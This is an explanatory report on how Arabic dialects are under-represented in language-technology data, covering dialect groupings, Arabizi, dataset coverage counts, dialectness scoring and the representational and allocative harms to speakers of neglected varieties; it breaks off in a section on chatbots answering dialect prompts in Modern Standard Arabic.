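# Arabic dialects missing from language-technology data: representational harm, allocative harm and minimal coverage

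## Arabic varieties and the data behind language technology

Arabic is a family of related varieties with more than 400 million daily users, according to *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a set of Arabic language models. It is an official language in 22 countries. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which is nobody's first language, is used in newspapers, contracts and schoolbooks. For almost everything else, people use dialectal Arabic, the regional varieties they grew up speaking, which have no official spelling.

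Language technology is software that handles text or speech, such as machine translation, dictation, chatbots and social media abuse filters. Developers build and test it with large collections of text and speech, and in Arabic those collections lean towards Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and a few well-regarded dialects. This can harm speakers of other varieties in two ways. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts, ranks or ignores a group, whether or not anyone loses a resource. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource, an opportunity or a fair decision from a group.

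### Diglossia

Linguists call it diglossia when a community uses a formal variety of a language for some purposes and an everyday variety for others. Charles Ferguson set out the idea in 1959, using Arabic as one of four examples. In his scheme, speakers use the "high" variety for a sermon and the "low" variety for a chat with friends.

In practice, speakers mix standard Arabic with dialect. In *Improving the Modeling of Arabic Varieties in NLP*, a doctoral thesis on natural language processing (NLP), Keleg (2026) notes that preachers switch to dialect to rephrase a difficult idea. Ferguson had already noticed an unstable, in-between Arabic that people use in semi-formal settings or with speakers of other dialects. In 1973 the Egyptian linguist El-Said Badawi described five levels of Arabic in Egypt alone, from the heritage language to the speech of people who cannot read, and held that nearly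 everyone can use more than one.

The word for "the man" in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is *al-rajul*. The Egyptian word differs by a single letter, while Levantine speakers may say *al-zalameh*, which has a different origin. Other words in a sentence offer similar choices, so a sentence can be slightly or heavily Egyptian. Researchers now measure this as the level of dialectness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

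### The six regional groups

Most work on Arabic sorts the dialects into six groups.

| Group | Countries and territories usually placed in it |
|---|---|
| Iraqi | Iraq |
| Levantine | Syria, Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine |
| Maghrebi | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Mauritania, Western Sahara |
| Gulf | Saudi Arabia, Oman, Qatar, Bahrain, United Arab Emirates, Kuwait |
| Yemeni | Yemen |
| Egyptian | Egypt, Sudan |

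Several of these placements are disputable. Grouping Sudan with Egypt is standard practice, but the two differ linguistically, and the history between the countries makes the pairing sensitive. Some linguists put Libya in its own group and Kuwait with Iraq. Algerian Arabic has absorbed so much vocabulary from Algeria's politics that Moroccans and Tunisians often cannot understand it, which is an argument against a single Maghrebi group. Keleg describes another scheme with only five regions that groups Iraq with the Gulf, and Yemen with Djibouti and Somalia.

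Researchers still disagree about how to divide Arabic dialects because speech changes gradually from place to place. Neighbours understand one another, but the small differences add up until people at the far ends of the range do not. Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian, and much less so than British and American English. No known set of linguistic features divides the whole Arab world into separate areas, so researchers mostly classify dialects by geography and national borders.

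Country labels also hide variation, since most Arab countries have urban, rural and Bedouin varieties. Egypt has five groups of sub-dialects, and the second most spoken is Sa'idi, the Arabic of Upper Egypt in the south. Yet Mohamed Eida, Dolan and colleagues observe in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) that in NLP, "Egyptian Arabic" has come to mean the speech of educated people in Cairo. Some data is divided more finely. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on an earlier generation of the Jais models, lists a translation corpus called MADAR that covers 25 dialects from different Arab cities. Each extra division requires collecting more text and finding more speakers.

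### Why one variety passes for another

The varieties share a script and much of their vocabulary, so readers and software are misled by false cognates, which are words or phrases that look the same in two varieties but mean different things. The best-known example is the Levantine courtesy *ya'tik al-'afiya*, "may you have good health", which a Moroccan hears as "go to hell" because the last word means "fire" in Moroccan Arabic. *Zahry* means "my luck" in Tunisia and "pink" in the Levant. *Zamel* is a common slur in Morocco, but in Yemen it is a kind of singing that has become popular during the war. A reader who knows the wrong variety will not doubt their reading of such words, because each has a meaning in the variety they know.

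Spelling is also a problem because people write dialect by ear, by analogy with MSA, or by a mixture of the two. Keleg reports a count of 27 written forms for the Egyptian phrase "he does not say it", though a few are not exact equivalents. The script can also hide differences that are obvious in speech. Egyptians and Levantines pronounce the letter *qaf* as a catch in the throat, and Gulf and Iraqi speakers pronounce it as a hard *g*, but writers often keep the MSA letter, so readers lose that clue to where they come from.

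Many people do not use the Arabic script at all. They write Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters, with numerals for sounds that English and French lack. The numerals 3 and 7 stand for two throat consonants because they resemble the Arabic letters. "My love" may appear as *7abibi*, *7bibi* or *7abebe*. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, cite an Algerian corpus with 69 spellings of "God willing" and note that *matar* can mean "airport" or "rain". Spelling habits can still reveal a dialect, since Algerian writers chose the French-looking *ch* roughly ten times as often as *sh*.

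In 2025 the same team asked 189 Arabic speakers whether Arabizi is a leftover from phones that could not display Arabic, as researchers have tended to assume, and the answers varied by country. Ten Egyptian respondents had stopped using Arabizi, compared with at most one each from Algeria, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia. A few Tunisians, Moroccans and Lebanese said they typed Arabic only in Arabizi. The team recruited through social media and research mailing lists, so these figures are weak evidence about whole populations, but they are consistent with *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025), which describes Arabizi as prominent in the Maghreb and less so in Lebanon and Egypt. A dataset limited to Arabic script will therefore miss more of what Maghrebi speakers write than of what Egyptians write.

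Arabic speakers also mix Arabic with other languages. English and French are common second languages in the region, and some schools and universities teach from English or French textbooks. France imposed its language on its colonies more forcefully than Britain did, which may be why French has influenced Moroccan, Algerian and Tunisian speech more than English has influenced Egyptian and Sudanese speech. Speakers commonly switch languages mid-sentence, and several of the survey's respondents liked Arabizi because it let them do this without changing keyboards.

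### Schooling, prestige and what people write

Children learn MSA at school, so how well adults handle it depends on how long they stayed there. Adult literacy in the Arab world was about 80 per cent, and 75 per cent for women, according to World Bank figures up to 2020. People with only basic literacy may still struggle to read a contract or a news analysis. Most Arabs can follow MSA to some degree, but few speak it spontaneously and easily. A voice assistant or public-service chatbot that works only in MSA will serve graduates best.

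MSA owes part of its prestige to schooling. The dialects also differ in prestige, though this doesn't reflect how well each works as a language. In Egypt, Cairene is seen as educated and modern, while Sa'idi speakers are stereotyped as rural and ignorant. Across the region, eastern dialects have more prestige than Maghrebi ones. Hachimi (2013) studied this hierarchy in *The Maghreb-Mashreq language ideology and the politics of identity*, using a pan-Arab television talent show to examine whose speech counts as authentically Arab.

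A dialect's prestige affects how much of it appears online. Mohamed Eida and colleagues describe a cycle in which speakers of well-regarded dialects have the means to get online and write as they talk, while speakers of stigmatised dialects may avoid using theirs even when they have access. In their account, technology built from the resulting text then works better for the first group, which gives the second even less reason to write. Sa'idi is indeed scarce in online Egyptian text. It is plausible that poor technology discourages people from writing, but their experiments did not test this.

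Internet access also affects which dialects have data. Keleg cites estimates that only 13.2 per cent of people in Chad were online in 2025, and the organisers of a series of dialect-identification competitions struggled to gather enough tweets from the Comoros. Funding has also reflected other priorities. The US military funded some early work on Iraqi Arabic that was meant for soldiers, and the data never became public.

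### Three uses of data

Developers use language data for three purposes, and a missing dialect causes a different problem in each.

Pretraining data is the raw, unlabelled text from which a language model learns to predict the next word. The model picks up whatever patterns are frequent, so if a dialect is rare in the data, the model will assign low probability to its ordinary forms. Mohamed Eida and colleagues measured this with 134 sets of matched sentences. They took sentences from a Sa'idi corpus, made a Cairene version of each, usually by changing one feature, and added a nonsense version as a control. They then checked which version each of five models rated most probable. Four models put the Cairene version first about 80 per cent of the time, and the fifth about half the time. When the Cairene version came first, the Sa'idi version still ranked above the nonsense one in around nine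 cases out of ten, so the models had learned some Sa'idi but rated it less probable than Cairene.

The models were small by current standards, and the team did not vary the training data, so the experiment cannot prove that scarcity caused the preference. One result suggests that it may have. Of the five models, only NileChat, which had received extra training on Egyptian text, preferred Egyptian to MSA. It still favoured Cairene over Sa'idi as strongly as the others did, apparently because the extra text was mostly Cairene.

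Developers sometimes remove dialects from training data on purpose. Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026), in *AQL-Lite*, ran 325 billion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned Arabic web text through a classifier and kept only the 275 billion it labelled as MSA. An earlier filter required at least 70 per cent Arabic characters, which would also exclude pages written in Arabizi. They chose MSA because the benchmarks they meant to use emphasise formal Arabic, and they warn against assuming that the model handles dialects well. The Jais team instead tried to add dialect data. In *Jais 3*, natural Arabic text makes up only about 19 per cent of the additional pretraining data, and translated and synthetic Arabic about 38 per cent, including a large amount of Arabizi. A language model produced the parallel dialect text by translating English conversations, which adds volume but does not record how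 dialect speakers talk.

Labelled training data pairs each item with the answer a system should learn to give. A post may be paired with the label "hateful" or "benign", and for speech recognition, a recording is paired with its transcript. When only some varieties have labelled data, the system applies the patterns it learned from them to the rest. A filter that learned to detect abuse from Moroccan posts alone could classify the Levantine wish for good health as an insult.

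Gaps in dialect data are common. *From FusHa to Folk* (2026), a study of how well Arabic models carry over between varieties, found no public data marking the names of people and places in the Gulf dialects of Riyadh and Muscat, and had to derive a rougher substitute from MADAR. Many of its other dialect datasets came from noisy online sources, so the researchers first used a dialect identifier to remove sentences in MSA or the wrong dialect. For speech data, *Arab Voices* (2026) describes a 2,041-hour collection that is mostly MSA from Al Jazeera broadcasts. It could not establish how the transcribers of a 668-hour Saudi collection had agreed on a way to spell dialect.

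For years the field expected MSA resources to make up for the lack of dialect data. In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) looks back on two decades of building those resources and counts that expectation among the failures. Models trained on MSA news made different kinds of errors on dialect, where they mishandled constructions that MSA does not have. This is one researcher's retrospective account rather than a measurement, but Zaghouani helped build the resources. Zaghouani adds that treating the prestige variety as "the language" and the others as variants of it is an assumption that designers build into their resources, not a neutral technical choice.

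Evaluation data consists of test items, with known answers, that developers hold back to measure a finished system. A gap in this data prevents developers from seeing how bad the system is and removes their incentive to improve it, as the choice of MSA-only text in *AQL-Lite* illustrates, but it does not make the system itself worse. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) shows what filling the gap involves. It uses the same 3,135 exam-style questions in five dialects, MSA and English, so a difference in score cannot come from harder questions in one language or dialect.

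The choice of score matters too. Accuracy, the share of items a system gets right, flatters a system when one class dominates the test. Suppose 90 sentences are MSA and 10 are dialectal. A program that answers "MSA" every time is 90 per cent accurate and has never found a dialectal sentence. Macro-F1 guards against this. For each class, precision is the share of the system's answers for that class that are correct, recall is the share of the class that the system finds, and F1 combines the two:

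F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, and every class counts equally however few items it has. The lazy program gets about 0.95 for MSA and 0 for dialect, so its Macro-F1 is about 0.47. Keleg gives a real case from a 2016 competition, in which systems had to tell sentences in a single variety from sentences that mixed MSA with Egyptian. The best system scored 0.93 on the first kind and 0.50 on the second, for a Macro-F1 of 0.715. That average looks respectable but obscures the low score on mixed sentences. Macro-F1 also doesn't give dialects equal weight unless they are the classes. If the classes are "hateful" and "benign" and nine-tenths of the posts in each are Egyptian, Macro-F1 will mostly measure how well the system handles Egyptian.

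## What it means for a dataset to cover a dialect

Suppose the makers of a dataset announce that it covers Jordanian Arabic. They could mean any of the following:

- "Jordanian" is on the list of labels that an item can carry.
- Jordanian items make up a fair share of the whole.
- Those items are dialectal, and not just standard Arabic that Jordanians wrote.
- The items come from many kinds of speaker and many parts of the country.
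- The test set includes Jordanian, so developers can see how well a finished system handles it.

A dataset can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. The speech collection ADI-17 is a good example.

### An uneven speech collection

ADI-17 holds 3,033 hours of speech from YouTube in 17 country dialects. Researchers use it to train programs for dialect identification, the task of working out which dialect a recording or sentence is in. Its test set has about two hours of speech for each dialect, but its training data is much less even. *ADI-20* (Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2025) reports that ADI-17 has 31 times as much Iraqi as Jordanian speech, and that Iraqi, Egyptian and Mauritanian together make up more than half of the training data. Jordanian therefore has a label and a place in the test set, but a tiny share of the training data. ADI-17 leaves out Tunisian, Bahraini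 and Modern Standard Arabic entirely, so a program trained on it has to assign a Tunisian speaker to some other country.

The team's extended version, ADI-20, adds about 143 hours of Tunisian, 271 of Bahraini and 68 of MSA, and brings Jordanian and Sudanese up to 53 hours each. It has 19 dialects, although the abstract describes it as covering the dialects of all Arabic-speaking countries. The team left countries such as Somalia and Eritrea for later because recordings were hard to get.

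Elleuch and colleagues also trained three sizes of Whisper, a speech model, to identify the dialect of a recording, using different amounts of training speech. The largest reached an F1 of 95.66 per cent with all of ADI-17, 95.16 with 53 hours per dialect and 92.96 with 10 hours per dialect. The smallest did slightly better with 53 hours per dialect (94.42) than with the full, uneven collection (93.80), although the 53-hour version also contained some new Jordanian and Sudanese speech. For identifying dialects, a modest amount of speech spread evenly across them seems to work about as well as a large, uneven collection.

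Those scores come from a test set of YouTube speech, which resembles the training data. On Casablanca, a collection of speech from television dramas, the model that had scored 95.66 fell to 58.89. The best model trained on ADI-20 scored 62.74. Jordanian caused the most errors, and the models often misclassified it as Egyptian or Syrian. The dramas differ from YouTube in acting and recording conditions as well as speakers, so a narrow range of speakers may explain only part of the drop. Still, a developer who tested only on ADI-17 would not have seen it.

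### Counting papers and datasets

Two reviews give counts by dialect for the whole field. Arabov (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research*, searched the titles and abstracts of 7,120 papers for the names of 11 varieties. Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni (2023), in *Toxic language detection*, examined all 54 Arabic datasets of abuse, hate speech and similar material that they could find and obtain by October 2023.

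| Variety | Papers that name it | Toxic-language datasets devoted to it |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 1,553 | 2 |
| Egyptian | 462 | 2 |
| Maghrebi | 341 | 7 (5 Algerian, 1 Moroccan, 1 Tunisian) |
| Levantine | 187 | 3 (all Lebanese) |
| Gulf | 105 | 3 (2 of them Saudi) |
| Iraqi | 79 | 0 |
| Najdi (central Saudi Arabia) | 35 | counted under Gulf |
| Yemeni | 28 | 0 |
| Sudanese | 20 | 0 |
| Hejazi (western Saudi Arabia) | 1 | counted under Gulf |
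| Hassaniya (Mauritania) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed or unspecified | not counted | 37 |

The paper count is more reliable for varieties with many papers than for those with few or none. MSA appears in over three times as many papers as Egyptian, and Egyptian in almost six times as many as Iraqi, and no plausible flaw in the search would reverse that order. Hassaniya has a count of zero, even though Mauritanian speech is one of the three largest parts of ADI-17 and *Arab Voices* includes the dialect in its benchmark. Arabov takes the zero to mean that the dialect is missing from the literature altogether, but the search matched only exact strings, so it probably missed papers that write "Mauritanian" or "Hassaniyya", as well as papers that use the dialect without naming it in the abstract.

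Arabov also cross-tabulated dialects with tasks. For summarisation, 76.9 per cent of the mentions are of MSA, 15.4 per cent of Egyptian and 7.7 per cent of Gulf Arabic, with none of any other dialect. These percentages would match counts of 10, 2 and 1 out of 13. The table shows that hardly anyone works on dialect summarisation, but it has too little data to rank the dialects with no mentions.

The toxic-language counts have a different weakness. Bensalem and colleagues labelled a dataset "mixed" whenever it was not entirely in MSA and its makers had not set out to collect one particular dialect. The label therefore doesn't measure which dialects a dataset contains. More than two-thirds of the datasets are labelled this way, and any of them might hold thousands of Iraqi posts or none. The zeros for Iraqi, Yemeni and Sudanese mean only that nobody had released a toxic-language dataset specifically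 for those dialects. Algerian has five, which is surprisingly many, and all five include Arabizi, which the makers of Arabic datasets usually throw away.

The ranking of dialects changes again when measured by hours of transcribed speech. The corpora listed in *Arab Voices* total roughly 5,500 hours whose main variety is MSA or Classical Arabic, the older language of the Quran, and about 700 hours of dialect. Almost 440 of those 700 hours come from a single Saudi broadcast collection in Hejazi and Najdi, although Arabov counts only one paper on Hejazi. Egyptian, the dialect with the most papers, has about 43 hours in the four corpora devoted to it. A claim that a dialect is "well covered" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to papers, datasets or hours, and for which task.

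### The dialect share of web text

The most recent measurement of dialect in written text comes from Boukhalfa and colleagues, who kept only Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) in their training data. Their classifier, trained on 70,000 hand-labelled samples, labelled 84.6 per cent of the tokens as MSA. The remaining 15.4 per cent, about 50 billion tokens, is an estimate of how much Arabic web text is at least partly dialectal.

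This estimate is probably too low. Before running the classifier, the team discarded nearly two-thirds of its crawl, including Arabizi and pages under 50 tokens, where short comments would be. The classifier also gave each page a single label, so a news article in Standard Arabic followed by comments in dialect counted entirely as one or the other. The team tested the classifier only on text similar to its training samples, so its error rate on the rest of the web is unknown.

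*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) puts Arabic at about 0.6 per cent of the pages in two 2025 releases of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which developers take much of their training text. If 15 per cent of that is dialectal, all Arabic dialects together make up around one page in a thousand. This calculation mixes pages with tokens and combines two different crawls, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

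Quality filters may reduce the share further. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained several classifiers to separate good pages from bad ones. Three used Arabic Wikipedia as examples of good text, in two cases with other curated text added. These sources are mostly formal, so a filter trained on them could easily rate a well-written dialectal page as poor text, and the developer would lose dialect data without deciding to exclude it. For its final dataset, the team preferred a different classifier, trained on pages that a language model had scored for educational value, but casual dialect writing could score badly on that as well.

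### Scoring how dialectal a sentence is

Both the web figure and the labels on most datasets depend on classifying text as either MSA or dialect, but much of what people write fits neither category. *ALDi* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2023) replaces this binary choice with a score, the Arabic Level of Dialectness.

The study used readers' comments from the websites of three newspapers, one Egyptian, one Jordanian and one Saudi. An earlier project had collected the comments and paid crowdworkers to rate each one as Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), a little dialectal, mixed or mostly dialectal. As a check, the project had also included sentences from the newspapers' articles, and the crowdworkers rated 94 per cent of those as MSA. Other researchers had used the project's dialect labels for years, but no one had published an analysis of the ratings.

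To build the score, the team turned the four ratings into the numbers 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Each sentence normally had ratings from three people, and its score is their average:

ALDi = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / 3

One comment, for instance, praises Egypt's education minister in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) but opens with the loanword "bravo". Two people rated it as MSA and one as a little dialectal, so it scores (0 + 0 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.11. Another comment switches between MSA and Egyptian. Two people rated it as a little dialectal and the third as mostly dialectal, so it scores 0.56. The team suspects that the third person read the MSA part with an Egyptian pronunciation, which the spelling allows. In a third comment, almost every word is Egyptian. Everyone gave it the top rating, so it scores 1.

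This produced 127,835 scored sentences. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Averaging their ratings keeps that disagreement in the score instead of forcing a single verdict.

The next step was to train a model to predict the score for new sentences. Keleg and colleagues used 80 per cent of the sentences for training and 10 per cent for testing, and kept all comments on the same article together so that the model could not benefit from having seen the same discussion. They measured the error as the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

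RMSE = √(average of (predicted score − human score)²)

Squaring the errors gives more weight to large ones. The model's error was 0.18. When one of the three raters moves up one step, the average rises by 0.11, so the typical error is a little more than one and a half such steps. An existing yes-or-no dialect classifier, with its answers read as 0 or 1, had an error of 0.49. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only the new model had trained on these comments and a yes-or-no answer can never match a score such as 0.56. But a third program, which could give intermediate scores by counting the Egyptian words in a sentence, still had an error of 0.30.

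The model's score also depends on which dialect feature a sentence contains. When the team rewrote short MSA sentences with a single Egyptian feature, Egyptian negation raised the score to about 0.9, while an Egyptian passive verb raised it only to 0.36. One weakness is that the feminine version of a sentence tended to score higher than the masculine one, perhaps because the training comments contained fewer feminine forms.

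In one speech, Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, read a prepared statement in MSA, answered a journalist's question about gas prices in a mixture of MSA and dialect, and then answered one about human rights in much more dialectal Arabic. The scale's scores rose in three steps, while the yes-or-no classifier missed the middle one.

### Dialect corpora that are mostly standard

Researchers can use such a score to check whether a dialect dataset contains dialect. *Arab Voices* scored the transcripts of 28 speech datasets this way. In MGB-2, a broadcast collection of more than 1,100 hours, about a quarter of the utterances showed at least a little dialect, but only 5.6 per cent scored as mixed or higher, and 1 per cent, or about 11 hours, as mostly dialectal.

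MGB-2 was presented as "multi-dialect" broadcast speech, although its creators estimated at the time that at least 70 per cent of it was MSA. *Ara-BEST-RQ* (Elleuch, Whetten and colleagues, 2026), which assembled a very large body of Arabic speech to train new speech models, lists one of its sources, MASC, as "MSA + 23 dialects" and another, QASR, as multi-dialect. The scores in *Arab Voices* show that both are predominantly MSA, although MASC's label suggests that it is one of the broadest dialect resources in existence.

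Recordings of telephone calls in Gulf, Iraqi and Egyptian Arabic scored as largely dialectal, as expected for casual conversation, but a small set of Yemeni conversations did not. The Yemeni speakers may have used unusually formal Arabic. The result could also arise because ALDi scores the written transcript, and many dialect words look the same as MSA when written without short vowels. ALDi was also trained on comments from Egyptian, Jordanian and Saudi newspapers, so its training data included little Yemeni Arabic.

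Some evidence suggests that the model works beyond the dialects it learned from. Keleg and colleagues ran it on a Bible corpus of 8,219 verses with Tunisian, Moroccan and MSA versions, and it clearly separated the dialect versions from the standard one, although Maghrebi Arabic was rare in its training data. On the speech transcripts, it agreed closely with a plain MSA-or-dialect classifier (a correlation of 0.91), so the simpler tool may be enough for a rough check of a whole corpus. The graded score matters more for choosing individual sentences.

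However, an ALDi score depends partly on whose ratings went into it, so it is not a neutral measure of distance from MSA. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* found that speakers of different regional dialects can rate the same sentence significantly differently, even when it is natural in all of their dialects.

### Sentences that belong to several dialects

A dialectness score of 0.8 does not show which dialect a sentence is in. Many sentences have no single correct dialect, yet at least 28 datasets label each sentence with exactly one country or region.

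*Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023) argued against giving each sentence a single dialect label. If a sentence is natural in both Jordan and Syria, the label "Jordan" is incomplete, whether it came from a person or from a tweet's location tag. It also makes the test unfair, since a system that answers "Syria" is marked wrong. The paper proposes estimating a dataset's maximal accuracy, the score a perfect system would get on average. Suppose 60 sentences in a test of 100 are possible in only one country, and the other 40 are equally natural in Jordan and Syria. If half of those 40 are labelled "Jordan" and half "Syria", a perfect system can only guess at them and will have about 20 marked wrong, so the maximal accuracy is 80 per cent.

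Keleg found that in 66 per cent of the cases counted as errors for a single-label model, both the model's answer and the official label were valid. At that rate, if such a model scored 70 per cent on a test, about 90 per cent of its answers would be valid.

The remedy is multi-label dialect identification, in which each sentence can have as many dialects as it fits. The first dataset built this way began with 1,050 dialectal tweets, spread evenly over 14 Arab countries according to their location tags. The annotation then went as follows:

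1. Thirty-three people, three from each of 11 countries, read every tweet.
2. Each of them judged whether someone from their own country could have written it. No one had to guess about a dialect that was not theirs.
3. Anyone who answered yes also rated how dialectal the tweet was, on a four-step scale like the one behind ALDi.
4. If at least two of a country's three annotators answered yes, the tweet counted as valid in that country.

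Keleg reports that three-quarters of the tweets could have come from two or more countries. The overlap also crosses regions. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* sorted the 11 countries into five regions and set aside 72 tweets that were not valid in any of them. Of the other 978, 56 per cent were valid in more than one region, and 116 (about 12 per cent) were valid in all five. Only 11 were exclusive to Yemen, which made up a region on its own. The Maghreb was the most distinct region, with 62 tweets valid in all the others but not there.

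Such overlap is more closely related to how dialectal a tweet is than to its length. The number of countries in which a tweet was valid had a correlation of −0.52 with ALDi, a measure of dialectness, and −0.28 with length, where −1 would mean that one quantity always falls as the other rises. Researchers had tended to explain the overlap by length because a three-word tweet contains few clues to its dialect, but many tweets of 16 to 25 words were also valid in several countries. Strongly dialectal sentences are usually valid in fewer places, and for the same reason outsiders find them harder to label consistently.

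These results come from tweets, with three people representing each country. Speech would probably overlap less, because pronunciation reveals many differences that spelling hides. The results still affect how to interpret a count of dialect items. A dataset with no "Yemeni" label may contain hundreds of sentences that a Yemeni could have written. A developer who needs 1,000 Yemeni sentences could also collect only sentences that are just as natural in Riyadh or Damascus, and a system trained on them would learn nothing specific to Yemen. A useful count has to give both the number of sentences valid in a dialect and how dialectal they are.

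### Location and other stand-ins for dialect

Asking 33 people about every sentence is slow, so most developers use a stand-in for dialect, usually location. For example, they collect posts from Egypt and treat them as Egyptian Arabic.

Location is an unreliable guide to dialect because people in every Arabic-speaking country also write MSA. *From FusHa to Folk* notes that the makers of three dialect models, for Saudi, Algerian and Egyptian Arabic, gathered their training text by location, so some of it may be MSA. The corpora in *Arab Voices* include recordings from Egypt, Tunisia and Algeria in which people read MSA aloud, so even a correct country label doesn't show that a recording is in dialect.

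A dataset's location labels may be wrong, or may record something other than where the speaker is from. Elleuch, Whetten and colleagues collected some 26,000 YouTube videos for their speech models but ignored the location tags, which they had found "consistently unreliable" as a guide to dialect. *Arab Voices* found that the location field gives the speaker's origin in some speech datasets and only the place of recording in others. In the second kind, a Sudanese guest on a Cairo talk show would count as Egyptian.

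Even an accurate country tag doesn't show the range of speech inside a country. Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Yemen each have at least two major dialects in the scheme that *Arab Voices* uses, and it was often impossible to tell which one a recording belonged to without more information about the speaker. Similarly, a collection of tweets from Egypt may contain almost no Sa'idi, the Arabic of Upper Egypt, and still be treated as a sample of the whole country. City-level tags would help only partly, because people who expect ridicule for their dialect may write in Cairene or MSA wherever they live. Speech datasets often record a speaker's gender and sometimes age, but rarely other details that could reveal such gaps, such as education or whether the speaker comes from a town or a village.

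Some developers instead search for words thought to belong to one dialect. *Barsha* ("a lot"), for example, is supposed to mark a sentence as Tunisian. A list of such words will quickly turn up thousands of posts, but *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* checked two published lists against the multi-label tweets and found that the words are not always exclusive to their supposed dialect. The method also makes the collected sentences less varied, since each must contain a word the developer already knew.

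The remaining option is to label recordings with a dialect identification program, as Elleuch and colleagues did for the recordings in their collection that had no dialect label. Their program scored 96 per cent on the ADI-20 test set, but nobody has reported how it does on unfamiliar speech. The earlier Whisper model scored nearly as high on the same kind of test and only 62.74 on television drama. The team's chart of hours per dialect therefore reflects both what is in the recordings and the program's tendency to favour some labels. They acknowledge that the collection is still uneven and that using the program to find more of the rare dialects would carry its biases into the new data. If it often mistakes Jordanian for Syrian, as its predecessors did, a developer could keep collecting Jordanian speech without seeing the Jordanian total rise.

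## Representational harm: when a variety is left out, replaced or ranked lower

Leaving a variety out of a dataset may harm its speakers even if none of them is denied a job, account or payment as a result, depending on how representational harm is defined. Researchers who use the term disagree about its definition.

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm in a 2017 conference paper on bias in machine learning. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) restated the distinction for language technology in *Language (Technology) is Power*. By their definition, a system causes representational harm when it represents some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

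Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided representational harm into four types in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*. They studied software that labels photographs, but each type has a plausible counterpart in Arabic.

| Type | What the system does | A possible Arabic case |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | Fails to recognise a group or the things bound up with its identity | A dialect identifier with no Tunisian label assigns Tunisians to another country |
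| Demeaning | Suggests that a group deserves less respect | A filter marks an ordinary Levantine blessing as abuse |
| Stereotyping | Repeats an over-general belief about a group | A story generator gives Sa'idi speech only to peasants |
| Reifying | Treats a group's boundaries as natural and fixed | A dataset gives every sentence exactly one country, as if dialects stopped at borders |

These types describe behaviour, but researchers disagree about what the harm itself is. Katzman and colleagues see it as a loss of social standing that affects every member of the group, including those who never use the system. Chien and Danks (2024) locate it in people's minds, for instance in stress or in how they feel about their own identity. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) contrast their view with Chien and Danks's in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They separate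 what a system does from what follows, just as asking for the salt is separate from receiving it, and argue that a system's behaviour causes representational harm when it entrenches a harmful social hierarchy.

By their definition, an output erases a group when it presents a hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is. An Arabic example is using "Egyptian Arabic" to mean the speech of educated Cairo.

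### Allocative harm and poor accuracy

Allocative harm is easier to recognise than representational harm. In a 2017 keynote talk, Crawford described allocative harm as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and representational harm as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise. The comparison appears in the online guide *bias i*. A deleted post affects an identifiable person on a known date, whereas a decline in how people regard Sa'idi speech can't be tied to a single person or date.

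One system can cause both representational and allocative harm. Blodgett and colleagues discuss toxicity filters that score tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than tweets without them. The harm is representational if the scores lead people to see the variety as offensive, and allocative if the platform deletes the tweets. Speakers who change how they write to avoid either outcome take on a further burden.

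An accuracy gap, a measured difference in performance, does not by itself show who is harmed or how. A speech recogniser might do badly on Yemeni recordings because they are noisy, without lowering anyone's standing. Conversely, a chatbot could understand every Sa'idi question and still write Sa'idi characters only as fools. Researchers often blur the distinction between accuracy gaps and representational harm. In their own survey of 146 papers, Blodgett and colleagues class performance differences as representational harm. Katzman and colleagues argue that the same kind of measurement can be evidence for any of their four types, so researchers need to state which harm they mean.

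### From omission to harm

The argument that a gap in data does representational harm has four premises:

1. The data omit a variety, or contain very little of it.
2. A system built on the data therefore treats the variety as absent or as a deviation from the norm.
3. This treatment lowers the standing of the people who speak it.
4. Lowering a group's standing wrongs its members even if they lose nothing else.

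Many Arabic varieties have little data, though few have none. But every dataset leaves something out, and most omissions harm no one. A corpus of Sa'idi novels contains little Cairene, for example, and it would be odd to say that this wrongs the people of Cairo. Under Corvi and colleagues' definition, omission does harm only where it reinforces a hierarchy that already disadvantages someone. Such a hierarchy disadvantages Sa'idi speakers but not Cairenes.

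Developers' claims about a model also matter. A model trained on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) leaves out the dialects, but a developer who sells it as "Arabic" rather than as an MSA model also presents one part of the language as the whole.

The easiest step to test is how a dialect's omission from the data affects a model's behaviour. Some of the evidence concerns models that answer dialect prompts in MSA, and the rest concerns models that prefer one dialect to another.

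### Dialect prompts and standard replies

An Egyptian who asks a chatbot a question in Egyptian Arabic may get a correct, polite answer in MSA. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) measures how often such replies occur. One of the researchers had needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian.

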